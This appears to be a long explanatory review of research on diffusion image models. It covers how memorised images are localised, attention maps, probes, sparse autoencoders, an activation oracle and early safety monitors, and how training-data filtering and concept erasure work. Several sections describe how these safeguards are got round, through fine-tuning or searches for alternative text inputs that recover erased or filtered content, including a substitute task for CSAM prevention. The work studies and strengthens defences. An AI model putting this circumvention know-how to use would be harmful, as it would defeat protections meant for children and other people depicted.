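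All 130 prompts used the same random seed, so the shared starting noise might explain some of the resemblance. Simonen and colleagues therefore collected 757,728 pictures that users had made from 189,432 short prompts. They used CLIP to group similar pictures, then discarded groups in which at least half of the prompts shared a word or the prompts were too close in meaning. Groups of similar pictures from unrelated prompts remained. The number of these groups depends on the settings, which the researchers chose after trying over 100 combinations and looking at the results.

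The word "hevonen" doesn't explain the woman or the bird, which probably come from what the model learned from its training images. Simonen and colleagues compare the latent space to a landscape in which known concepts are hills and default images come from the plains between them. The metaphor is plausible, but they could not test it on Midjourney.

### Closed weights are a separate obstacle

Midjourney does not publish its weights or training data, so Simonen and colleagues could compare prompts with pictures but couldn't blank out text vectors, as Kim and No did, or find out which network produced the bird. They also couldn't rule out that Midjourney changes unfamiliar prompts before the image model receives them. To estimate which words the model had not learned, they searched a public collection of captioned pictures that other developers have used.

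Open weights would allow these experiments, but they would not supply the three directions in the example above or a vocabulary for patches. *Unmaking AI Imagemaking* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) made a similar distinction early on. Outsiders don't know a closed product's exact parameters and have little access to its data. Stable Diffusion was much more open, but its owner kept parts of the process confidential, and what it published was often "technically dense and opaque".

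### Does a memorised picture have an address?

If a model stores each piece of knowledge in a specific part of its network, that part should be easiest to find for memorised pictures. A researcher knows which training image the model has memorised and can check whether the model still produces it after she changes part of the network. A concept such as "doctor" is harder to test because the model learns it from many pictures and no single output is correct.

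Hintersdorf and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion 1.4 using 500 prompts known to trigger memorised images. They focused on the layers that compute the values in cross-attention and looked for neurons whose activations were unusual compared with those for ordinary prompts. They switched these neurons off until different random starts no longer led to nearly the same first denoising step. Then they switched them back on one at a time and kept in the set only those whose return restored the copying.

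For exact copies, a median of four neurons remained. Switching these off reduced similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 0.80. In 28 cases a single neuron was enough. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) reached a similar conclusion for other layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, where different groups of memorised prompts led to very similar sets of neurons.

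Some pictures seemed to be stored in specific places in the network. But Hintersdorf and colleagues warned that the neurons they had identified only trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out, a caveat that turned out to be important.

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, tested whether the pictures had really gone. The team, which included all five researchers behind *Finding NeMo*, removed the neurons that the earlier method identified and then looked for other text vectors that would still produce the same images. The model reproduced 98% of the images from their original prompts before the removal and 20% afterwards. With other text vectors, it still reproduced 99% after the removal. A second method, which removes individual weights, reduced reproduction from the original prompts to 0%, but other vectors still recovered 72% of the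 images.

A long enough search can make the model reproduce arbitrary images, not only memorised ones. But Kowalczuk and colleagues found that this took more than ten times as much searching, and that the search they used for memorised images recovered at most 2% of images the model had not memorised. The test therefore depends on how much searching the researchers allowed, but the gap between the two kinds of image is so wide that the exact limit hardly matters.

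Kowalczuk and colleagues also found 100 widely scattered sets of text vectors that reproduced the same image. The network's activations varied about as much across these sets as across prompts for different memorised images. The two removal methods selected different weights depending on the starting text vectors. For the second method, the overlap between two selections was below 60% in most layers. The earlier method seemed more consistent, with over 80% overlap in all but one layer, but this was mainly because it found nothing to remove in several layers, which counted as perfect agreement. The researchers conclude that memorisation is not local, and they had much more success removing images when they retrained all the weights.

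A year later, Lian and colleagues again argued for a location. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which do the attention calculation in parallel. The researchers compared each head's attention with and without the prompt, and scored the difference as

score = 1 − cosine similarity

For memorised prompts, a few heads in the first four cross-attention layers had unusually high scores. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads in a layer reduced copying substantially, while weakening the three lowest had almost no effect. The researchers then removed the prompt's specific contribution from the top three heads in different groups of layers. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

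| Cross-attention layers changed | Similarity to training image | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| First four | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Second four | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Third four | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Last four | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| All except the first four | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| All 16 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The first four layers matter most. But changing the other twelve together also cut similarity by more than half, which would be odd if the memory were stored only in the first four. The pictures also matched the prompt much less well, so part of this drop may be due to a general loss of picture quality.

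Lian and colleagues don't mention *Finding Dori*, and they tested only the prompts that originally triggered the copying. The 2024 method also did well on that test. Their method chooses heads separately for each prompt, so it doesn't show that an image is in the same place for every input. The two results are compatible if the original prompts reach the memorised image through a few heads, while the information needed to draw it is spread more widely and other inputs reach it by other routes. So far, researchers can often locate the part of a model that triggers a memorised image, but they have not shown that they can locate the image itself.

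Theory also gives a reason to expect ordinary knowledge to be harder to find. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simple two-layer denoising network with few training examples for its size can reach a solution in which individual neurons store individual examples. A memorised picture then strongly activates a few neurons. With many similar examples, the weights capture what the examples have in common, and a new picture activates many neurons more evenly. When the researchers trained such a network on five photographs of faces, the faces were visible in its weights, but after training on 10,000 they were not.

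The proof covers only the simple network, but the researchers observed the same contrast in larger models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that this contrast also helps explain their result, since many inputs may be close enough to push the network into the same memorised state. If Zhang and colleagues are right, whatever makes the doctor a man is probably more spread out than any memorised picture.

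Some researchers no longer try to find memorised images in a model's weights. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) accepts that the weights may contain them and aims only to keep them out of the model's output.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its close relatives. According to Kowalczuk and colleagues, version 1.4 is the only model with a large public set of known memorised prompts. Newer models copy less because their developers removed more duplicates from the training data, so they give researchers fewer cases to test.

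### How far tools for language models carry over

Researchers who study language models can use established software, such as TransformerLens and NNsight, to record and change activations. These models repeat the same few kinds of component from layer to layer, so a method written for one model often works on another with little change.

Prakash and colleagues built DreamReader because they found the tools for image models fragmented. One existing tool examines the text encoder, another changes cross-attention, and a third displays individual attention heads. Each works at fixed places in the model, which makes it hard to combine them or follow a property from one network to the next. NNsight also works with diffusion models, but it provides only general functions for tracing and editing, so users must build the experiments themselves. DreamReader lets users choose the component and the denoising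 step in the same way for several kinds of experiment.

Methods for interpreting language models carry over only in part. Prakash and colleagues took a method that learns a small change to a language model's activations and used it to add spectacles to people and characters drawn by SDXL-Turbo. They trained it on about 1,000 pairs of prompts with and without spectacles. For Simba, the lion cub from *The Lion King*, the change worked in the first part of the U-Net. For Jack Sparrow, the pirate from *Pirates of the Caribbean*, it worked best in the last part, but the picture matched his name less well. Other prompts remained difficult. These results suggest that the right place to intervene can depend on the prompt. They also show that the method can work, but with only a few test prompts and no overall success rate, they give little idea of how often it does.

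Both image models in these experiments use a U-Net. The software should be easier to adapt to diffusion transformers, which share their architecture with language models but predict noise instead of words.

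## What researchers can read from inside a model

Nobody can yet fully explain how an image model comes to draw the doctor as a man, but researchers can read quite a lot about a picture from the model's activations, often before anything is visible. What they can conclude depends on the method. An attention map shows which part of the picture a word acts on, while a probe shows that the activations contain particular information. Researchers have to change a component and look at the resulting picture to show that the component affects it.

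### Where a word acts

In a model with cross-attention, each position in the image gives every word of the prompt a weight. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, turned these weights into maps. For the word "desk", each attention head produces a small grid of weights at each denoising step. The program enlarges all the grids to the size of the picture and adds them up:

map(word, x, y) = Σ weight(layer, head, step, word, x, y)

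To get an outline of the desk, it keeps the points where the total is at least 40% of the map's highest value.

The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.0. They outlined the objects in 200 generated pictures by hand and compared these outlines with the maps using intersection over union (IoU), the area that two outlines share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If the map marks 100 points, the desk covers 100 points, and 75 points are in both, the IoU is 75 / 125 = 0.6. The maps scored about 0.6 on average, even when the researchers swapped nouns at random to create unlikely scenes. Marking the whole picture scored about 0.2, and CLIPSeg, a network trained to outline objects, scored just over 0.7.

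The maps also showed that the model wrongly applied adjectives to areas far beyond the objects they described. When the researchers kept the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole picture changed. This may be why adding "Japanese" to a DALL·E 3 prompt changed the background as well as the man.

Adding up the attention maps from all heads treats the heads as equally informative. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) instead uses scores for how strongly each head responds to a given concept.

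Newer models need a different method, because their text vectors change along with the picture. Their attention maps also cover only words in the prompt, so to get a map for "window", the engineer would have to add the word to the prompt, which would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 by feeding extra words into the network alongside the prompt. Information can pass from the image to these words, but not from them to the image or the prompt, so the picture stays the same. At each layer, the program compares the attention output for each extra word with the output for each patch of the image, then averages the results over the layers.

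Helbling and colleagues tested their maps on real photographs, including 4,276 from ImageNet, and report that the maps outlined objects better than 11 other methods that need no extra training. This is good evidence that the network's activations contain the locations of objects, but weaker evidence about what determines the content of the images it generates, because the test used existing pictures.

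An attention map can also mislead because it shows the weights but not the values. A word with a weight of 0.88 contributes little if its value is close to zero. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, much of the information about the doctor reaches the image network through the end marker and the padding, which a map for "doctor" leaves out. Even a perfect map would show the engineer only where the word affects the image, not why the person there is a man.

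### Whether the information is present

A probe can test whether the activations contain a particular property, such as the doctor's sex. The simplest kind calculates

score = w · h + b

where h is a list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The earlier check for snow was a probe of this kind, with weights chosen by hand. Normally a researcher records activations from many generations, labels the finished pictures, and trains the probe to predict the labels.

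Yamamoto and colleagues cite an early example from 2023, in which Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg showed that simple probes could read, at early denoising steps, the depth of a scene and which area the main object would occupy. A flat picture contains no distances, so the network had apparently learned something about the layout of scenes. In 2026, Katarzyna Zaleska and colleagues found that linear probes can separate the choices a model makes when the prompt leaves something open, such as the doctor's gender.

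A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. If most of the men in the labelled pictures wear ties, a probe for men may have learned to detect ties instead. Even if it detects men, later layers may not use the activations it reads.

### Whether a component matters

Researchers can test whether a component affects the picture by changing its activations. In activation patching, they generate two pictures from the same starting noise, for example with the prompts "a house with a red door" and "a house with a blue door". They then repeat the first generation, but replace one component's output with what it produced in the second. If the door turns blue, the component affects the door's colour.

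In two 2024 papers, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues used interventions to find where image models store knowledge of objects, styles and facts. But a component may be essential for one prompt while other inputs bypass it, as the work on memorised pictures showed.

Another problem is that replacing a neuron's output affects every concept the neuron helps represent. Researchers train sparse autoencoders because they want to change one concept at a time.

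### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns a list of activations, h, into a much longer list of coefficients, z, most of which are zero. A decoder multiplies each coefficient by a learned direction, called a feature, and adds up the results to get an approximation of the original activations, ĥ. Training minimises a loss, given here in the form used by *CASL* (2026):

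loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the activations and their approximation. The second is the sum of the coefficients' sizes, weighted by λ.

The two-neuron example shows why the second term is necessary. Suppose the activations are −1 and 1.74, which is twice the snow row. The autoencoder could describe them as 2 × snow, or as 1 × stethoscope + 3 × snow + 1 × guitar, because the three arrows cancel out when added in equal amounts. Both descriptions reproduce the activations perfectly. With λ = 0.1, the first has a loss of 0.2 and the second a loss of 0.5, so training favours the description with only snow in it.

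Many recent autoencoders use a simpler rule and keep only the k largest coefficients. Both kinds learn feature directions from the activations alone, so people or other networks have to name the features afterwards. *CASL* adds a second stage that uses labelled examples to match features with concepts people have defined.

### When layout and style settle

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study when Stable Diffusion 1.4 determines different properties of a picture. They generated pictures from 200,000 prompts, with 50 denoising steps each, and recorded activations from three places in the U-Net at the first, middle and last steps. They trained a separate autoencoder for each place and step. Each autoencoder had 5,120 features for activations of 1,280 numbers, and used at most 10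 or 20 features at any one position.

To name the features, the researchers generated pictures from another 40,000 prompts and used other networks to label and outline the objects in them. They gave a feature an object's label, such as "dog", if the area where the feature was active overlapped the object's outline with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. This works well for objects but not for styles, which have no outline, so the researchers chose the style features partly by looking at pictures.

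They then used the labelled features to predict where each object in a prompt would appear. With features from the narrowest part of the U-Net at the very first step, when the model's own estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognisable, the predictions had an IoU of about 0.26. Two areas of equal size with that IoU overlap by only about 41%. For comparison, marking the whole picture scored about 0.2 in the test by Tang and colleagues, though on different pictures. The predictions had improved a great deal by the middle step and hardly changed after that.

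The stronger evidence comes from interventions. To move a dog to the top left of the picture, the researchers added the dog features to the activations there and subtracted them everywhere else. They tried this with ten kinds of object in each quarter of the picture, and used another network to locate the object in the result. To change the style, they added a feature for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes across the whole picture. They counted this as a success if the new picture had a higher CLIP similarity to the feature's labels than the original did.

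| When they intervened | Object in the chosen quarter | Closer to the chosen style | Change in the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, and 0 means they are identical. An object would land in the correct quarter of the picture by chance 25% of the time. Compared with that rate, the late interventions had no effect on layout and the middle ones had little. In the middle of the process, adding the book features sometimes turned a nearby teacup into a book instead of moving the book.

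The percentages make the style results look clearer than they are, because any increase in CLIP's score counted as a success, and a random change might raise the score about half the time. But the average increase was about three times as large for interventions at the middle stage as for those at the other stages. Early interventions changed the picture most, but they rearranged the scene instead of giving it the style, and late ones changed little except fine texture.

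The researchers intervened ten times as strongly to move objects in the early stage as in the middle, which could explain some of the difference between 80% and 35%. They needed the extra strength because the U-Net has connections that bypass the place where they intervened. For the cartoon style, they tried a wide range of strengths and found the same pattern each time.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, studied SDXL Turbo, which can make a picture in a single step, and found a similar order across the network's blocks instead of over time. One early block seems to set the composition, a later one adds details, and the last one they studied affects colour, texture and style. The features they learned from single-step generation also worked in the ordinary version of SDXL, which uses many steps.

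### What the features leave out

A sparse autoencoder only approximates a model's activations. Researchers measure how closely with explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the approximation captures. In Tinaz and colleagues' experiments, it ranged from 36% to 78%, depending on the place in the model, the step and the number of features allowed. In the narrowest part of the U-Net, 20 features per position explained 63% of the variation at the first step and 57% at the middle one. The features don't capture the rest, and nobody knows what it contains. An engineer who searched the features for signs of a prohibited subject and found none could still have missed signs in the 43% left unexplained at the middle step.

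Surkov and colleagues measured how this error changes pictures. They replaced one block's output with an approximation made of ten features per position. The approximation explained between 59% and 74% of the variance, depending on the block, and the resulting pictures differed from the originals by an average LPIPS of 0.15 to 0.26. Using more features per position reduces the error but makes the description harder to read. Both teams therefore kept the original activations in their interventions and only added or subtracted features. This avoids the approximation error, but it also means that a successful intervention doesn't show that the list of features is complete.

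Some features have no clear meaning. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. They suspect that the autoencoder uses these to reduce its error when it can't find enough meaningful features. In other cases, several features were active in the same area, for instance on the food in a bowl, and it was unclear whether they represented different properties of it.

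Critics of sparse autoencoders in language model research argue that simpler methods often work as well or better. Surkov and colleagues tested this for images. They generated images of a pig and a bunny from the same noise, then inserted the strongest features from the pig's area into the bunny's area. They also tried this with individual neurons, and with all the activations from the area at once. The test covered nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 examples of each.

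In eight of the nine kinds of edit, transferring features brought the picture closer to the new description than the other methods did for the same amount of change. The exception was removing an object, where the object often just moved elsewhere. But the researchers called the simplest method, copying all the activations, "highly effective", and their own method came to resemble it as they transferred more features.

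The main advantage of features is therefore finer control, since a researcher can transfer a few of a pig's properties without the rest. Features can also reveal properties nobody thought to look for. A probe may be enough for an engineer who already knows what she is looking for and has labelled examples.

### Asking questions about an unfinished picture

Researchers need a separate probe for each question, and they have to name a feature before they can use it. Yamamoto and colleagues wanted to ask any question in ordinary language, so they trained a language model, the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, to answer questions about activations.

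The oracle reads activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which took 28 steps to make each picture in this study. The model processes 1,024 image tokens at each step. A small network compresses their activations into 64 vectors. These go into the input of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, followed by a question such as "What colour is the hat?" The researchers trained separate oracles for steps 6, 13 and 21.

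The training data came from 500,000 generations, with about five questions for each. Some questions were about details the prompt stated, and others were about details it left open, such as the colour of the letter A in the earlier example. A language model wrote the questions and answers from the prompts and finished pictures. Training each oracle took about nine days on one graphics processor.

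To test the oracles, the researchers asked 6,000 questions about 1,000 new generations. They compared the answers with those of a slightly larger model that can view images, which was given the best picture available at the same step, made by estimating the clean latent and decoding it. They also tested the oracles with no activations and with activations from a different picture, to measure how often they could guess correctly.

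The oracle beat all of these at every step. These are the results at step 6, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge:

| What the model received | Correct on things the prompt stated | Correct on things it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Activations from another picture | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Decoded picture at step 6 | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Activations at step 6 | 55.3% | 66.6% |

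The second column makes sense only alongside the first row. The oracle could guess 36% of the open details from the question alone, so its score of 67% overstates how much it reads. It closed about 48% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score, compared with 12% for the model that viewed the picture.

Activations also contain information from the prompt, which could have given the oracle an unfair advantage. The researchers therefore gave the prompt to two other models, one with the decoded picture and one without. Both answered 80–90% of the questions about the prompt correctly, far more than the oracle, so there is no reason to use an oracle for these questions. But the oracle did better on details that the prompt left open. It must have extracted information about the picture that was not in the prompt and was hard to make out in the decoded image.

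Some features of an image become readable earlier than others. Between steps 6 and 21, answers about the arrangement of objects, the lighting and the viewpoint improved only a little, and the researchers conclude that the model determines these early. Answers about texture, colour, clothing, hair and the exact type of an object improved much more. Answers about colour and material improved mostly before step 13, and those about the number of objects improved mostly later.

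This broadly agrees with what Tinaz and colleagues found, although they used a different method and model architecture. But the information may already be present at step 6 in a form that the oracle can't read, so a wrong answer at that step doesn't show that the outcome is still undetermined.

Yamamoto and colleagues also describe a very similar study by Omer Dahary and colleagues, released in October 2026. Dahary's team used a diffusion transformer's text tokens instead of its image tokens, and studied only pictures of a single person. They also found a lot of information about the final picture at early steps.

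### Changing the picture through the oracle

The oracle might have learned accidental patterns in the activations that play no part in making the picture. To test this, the researchers used it to change pictures. They added a small set of trainable weights to the image model and adjusted them until the oracle gave the answer they wanted. For a pencil sketch, they asked "What medium is the image made in?" and trained the weights so that "Pencil" became more likely than "Photography". The loss for each question was

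loss = log(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where a and b are the average log-likelihoods per token that the oracle gives to the wanted and unwanted answers. If a is −1 and b is −3, the loss is 0.13. If the two are the other way round, it is 2.13. A second term kept the answers to general questions, such as what the main subject was, close to what they had been before.

If the oracle's answers had depended on meaningless patterns, this training would have changed them without producing pencil sketches. The researchers tested each of eight properties, including four artistic styles, rain and evening light, on 32 new prompts. They compared the results with Concept Sliders, an existing method that trains similar weights from a pair of contrasting descriptions. They also repeated their method with the image-viewing model in place of the oracle.

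Completely replacing a picture is an easy way to make it look like a sketch. The researchers therefore set limits on how much the pictures could change on average, using a measure of visual difference called DreamSim:

| Limit on change (DreamSim) | Oracle | Concept Sliders | Image-viewing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40.6% | 16.8% | 16.4% |
| 0.4 | 67.6% | 56.6% | 27.3% |
| 0.5 | 81.2% | 75.8% | 31.2% |

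At the strictest limit, the oracle succeeded in 104 of 256 pictures and Concept Sliders in 43. At the loosest limit, their success rates differed by only about five percentage points, so the oracle's main advantage is that it changes less of the rest of the picture. At the strictest limit, the oracle's success rate ranged from 84% for watercolours to 22% for anime and pencil sketches. The researchers chose the best strength for each method using the same prompts they used to report the results, so all the figures are probably somewhat too high.

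They also used the oracle to find which parts of the image model matter for a property. They divided most of the network into 1,375 components and used the oracle's answers to estimate how much each contributed. They tested the estimates with activation patching, generating pairs of pictures that differed in one property, such as the colour of a door, and swapping the outputs of the highest-scoring components at every step. Swapping four components changed the property in 56% of cases, and swapping 32 changed it in 86%. Swapping the same numbers of randomly chosen components changed it in 8% and 13%.

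Often, 32 components, about 2% of the total, are enough to change a property, but the same components can also affect other properties. The first block's multilayer perceptron, a part of the network that processes each token separately, scored highly for every property the researchers examined. Training new weights in only the top eight components for a property succeeded in 34% of cases, compared with 17% when the researchers used the top eight for a different property. This suggests that properties are concentrated in different parts of the network, but that these parts overlap.

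### Stopping a picture before it exists

These methods could let operators add a safety check between the input filter and the output filter. A monitor that reads activations at step 6 could stop a generation with roughly three quarters of the steps left, before the prohibited picture is produced, and save most of the computation. Operators could also allow more harmless prompts that sometimes lead to prohibited pictures, because they could stop only the generations heading toward a prohibited picture.

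Researchers have already built such monitors. According to Yamamoto and colleagues, Wukong, a system Mingrui Liu and colleagues published in 2026, detects unsafe generations early enough to stop them. Other teams use small probes to predict whether a picture will be poor, and stop those generations to save time. The theorems about external filters don't apply to these monitors.

The oracle is not ready to serve as a safety check. It gets a third of the answers wrong at step 6, which is far too many, although a probe trained to detect a single prohibited subject might do much better. The researchers also removed sexual and other unsuitable material from three of their prompt collections, which supplied nearly half of the training prompts. The oracle was therefore trained on few of the pictures that a safety monitor would most need to recognise, and its test results do not measure how well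 it would recognise them.

Timing is also a difficulty, because the arrangement of a scene is readable early but many rules depend on details that appear later. A monitor would probably need the face to detect whether a picture shows a particular real person, and stopping once the face is readable may save less computation. Operators can check several times, but each oracle works well only near the step it was trained for. A model with four steps, such as Qwen-Image-2.0, also gives operators fewer chances to stop generation.

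Early monitors would also stop some harmless pictures. An operator could reduce these errors by stopping only the clearest cases early and leaving doubtful ones to the output filter, which can check the finished picture.

### What nobody can read yet

Each of these methods covers only part of a model. Surkov and colleagues trained autoencoders on 4 of the 11 blocks through which text enters SDXL Turbo's image network, and Tinaz and colleagues studied three places at three of 50 steps. The oracle reads 3 of 24 blocks. The researchers chose places where they expected to find a lot, which is sensible for research, but a safety reviewer would also need to know what happens elsewhere. Prakash and colleagues note that language models have dedicated software for training and analysing sparse autoencoders, but image models had no equivalent before their toolkit.

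It is also hard to know whether a reading is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model is doing. The oracle can produce a fluent answer even without any activations, and a user can't tell a good guess from a real reading. It was trained on facts about finished pictures, not on causes. If the engineer asked it at step 6 whether the doctor will be a man, it might well answer correctly, but it has no training that could make its explanation of why reliable. She would have to test that explanation by intervening.

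The accuracy figures are also somewhat uncertain. The same language model wrote the oracle's training questions and judged most of its answers. The researchers repeated the test at step 6 with Gemini as the judge, and it agreed with the first judge in over 90% of cases, but they did not check the judgements against human ones. They also trained each oracle only once and on a single image model, because training was expensive.

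The largest gap in this research is that it doesn't cover the products most people use. The studies examined Stable Diffusion, SDXL and Flux, whose weights researchers can download. Only the companies that own closed models could run the same tests on them. Tinaz and colleagues expect other diffusion models to learn similar concepts, because they all learn to remove noise, and the oracle's results for a newer architecture fit this expectation. But it may not apply to autoregressive models.

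## Removing unwanted content from the model itself

Developers can try to make a model that cannot draw unwanted pictures at all, rather than filter its inputs and outputs. They can remove pictures from the training data or change the weights after training. This matters most for open models, because people who download them can switch off any filter.

### Filtering the training data

A model can draw things that its training data never showed, so leaving unwanted pictures out of the data may not stop the model from producing them. A model trained on pictures of doctors and pictures of trapeze artists can probably draw a doctor on a trapeze. Researchers call this ability composition. Every word of a prompt affects the picture through attention, whether or not the words ever appeared in the same caption.

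Composition makes child sexual abuse material hard to prevent. Even if a developer removes every abuse image from the training data, the model may combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it learned from adult pornography. Thorn and All Tech Is Human therefore recommend removing images of children from training data that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow such recommendations.

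Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how well removing a concept from the training data works. Experiments with real abuse images would have been illegal and unethical, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Just as abuse images combine children with sexually explicit conduct, the substitute combines children with glasses. The researchers removed children from the data and left glasses in, because "a person under 18" is easier to define than sexually explicit conduct. An earlier team removed all people from a model's training data and then could not get the model to draw people at all, but few users would want such a model.

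Before developers can remove pictures of children from training data, they have to find them. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic detectors, which used the pictures, the captions or both. In a test set of about 10,000 pictures of people, the best detector found 93.9% of the pictures with a child, but it also flagged 35% of those without one. The researchers then used it to filter CC3M, a collection of 2.3 million captioned pictures from the web. This removed 27% of the collection, although only about 7% of the pictures showed a child, and still left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children. At the same miss rate, filtering a collection of billions would leave millions of pictures of children.

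The researchers trained models with Stable Diffusion's architecture on CC3M and on LAION-Face, a collection of 34 million pictures with faces, with and without filtering. They asked people to judge the generated pictures. Filtering made the unwanted combination, a child wearing glasses, harder to produce. Raters were less confident that the pictures showed it, and the children they did recognise looked seven to eight years older.

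To measure the difficulty, the researchers calculated how many attempts someone would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of about 23% per attempt. This would hardly stop a determined person. The operator of a closed product could combine data filtering with other checks, but the study did not test this combination.

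Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new pictures) undid most of the protection. The filtered models then needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones, though the children in their pictures still looked about three years older.

A better detector would not solve this problem. To simulate perfect filtering, the researchers chose Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. They could not get a picture of it with prompts alone, but after fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones, though "none" applies only to people willing to fine-tune a model. Someone who only writes prompts faces the same small obstacle with either kind.

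Filtering also changed harmless pictures, much as OpenAI's removal of sexual images had made its earlier models less likely to draw women. The filtered models drew mothers who looked older. Those trained on LAION-Face were also worse at drawing playgrounds and more often drew women in the style of a painting. A detector with fewer false positives prevented some of these effects on LAION-Face but caused new ones on CC3M, where the model became worse at drawing playgrounds. A standard measure of picture quality showed few significant changes, so a developer who relied on it might never notice these side effects.

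Commercial models are trained on far more pictures. Creţu and colleagues expect that this would leave enough pictures of playgrounds for the model to learn what they look like, but it would also leave more pictures of children. They also acknowledge that real abuse images are more complex than their substitute, so the numbers may be different for real ones.

### Erasing a concept after training

Training a large model again for every unwanted subject would be very expensive. Concept erasure changes the weights of a finished model instead. In 2023 Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which uses guidance in reverse. They wanted a new model that makes a picture less probable the more strongly the original model connects it with the unwanted concept:

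P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

Here x is the picture at some level of noise, c is the concept, P is the original model's probability, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The next step takes the logarithm of both sides and then the gradient, which is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest:

∇ log P_new(x) = ∇ log P(x) − η ∇ log P(c | x)

By Bayes' rule, the last gradient is the difference between two others:

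∇ log P(c | x) = ∇ log P(x | c) − ∇ log P(x)

At each step, a diffusion model's noise prediction estimates such a gradient, apart from a negative factor. The same relation therefore holds for the predictions:

target = unconditional − η × (conditional − unconditional)

The conditional prediction uses the concept's name as the prompt. A frozen copy of the original model calculates the target, and training adjusts a second copy until its prediction for that name matches the target. The developer doesn't need to collect any pictures.

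For the latent value of 1.3 in the earlier example, the original model predicts noise of 0.20 for an empty prompt and 0.30 for "Van Gogh". With η = 1, the edited model's target for "Van Gogh" is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. If the edited model is then prompted for a Van Gogh with guidance of w = 5, the combined prediction is 0.20 + 5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.30. The original model would have given 0.70, so guidance now pushes the picture away from Van Gogh instead of towards it.

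Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from 2024, needs no training at all. It changes the cross-attention matrices that turn each text vector into a key and a value. UCE looks for a new matrix that gives "Van Gogh" the output that a harmless word used to have, and changes the output for a list of other words as little as possible. In simplified form, it minimises

Σ ‖W_new e − W d‖² + Σ ‖W_new p − W p‖²

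where W is the old matrix, e is the vector of a word to erase, d is the vector of its replacement, and p is the vector of a word to preserve. This kind of problem has a closed-form solution, which means that a program can calculate the best matrix directly instead of approaching it through training. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, found that UCE took less than a minute on one graphics processor and ESD 106 minutes.

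A made-up matrix with a single row, (2, 1), shows how such an edit can affect other words. The vectors for "Van Gogh", (1, 0), and "sunflower", (0.6, 0.8), both give an output of 2. The developer wants to lower the output for "Van Gogh" to 1 and keep the output for "sunflower" at 2. Changing the row to (1, 1.75) does both. But it also lowers the output for "Munch", whose vector is (0.8, 0.6), from 2.2 to 1.85, because the developer had not listed "Munch" as a word to change or to preserve.

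Newer methods mostly try to make erasure harder to undo. RECE repeats a closed-form edit for text vectors that still bring the concept back. STEREO first searches for inputs that bring the concept back, then fine-tunes the model against them. Others, such as *Concept Corrector* (2025), leave the weights unchanged and suppress the concept during generation.

There is no agreed best method, partly because developers have tested their own work in different ways. According to Moon and colleagues, the original tests of ESD and UCE used a single prompt for each object, style or celebrity. *eval-unlearn*, released in September 2026, is an attempt to compare methods fairly. It runs them on the same base model, scores them on nine measures and publishes the results on a leaderboard.

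### Destroyed or only out of reach

If an edited model no longer draws a church when prompted for one, it may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it in response to the word "church". The second is plausible for UCE, which changes only how words enter the image network.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call the first outcome destruction and the second avoidance. They tried to tell them apart by applying seven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and erasing 13 concepts, ten objects and three painters' styles. Besides ordinary prompts, they searched for other text inputs that would produce the concept. They also let the original model do the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and had the edited model finish the picture. An image classifier decided whether the concept was present:

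| Method | Concept present with an ordinary prompt | After a search for other inputs | After finishing the original model's picture | Unrelated concepts drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD, U-Net | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
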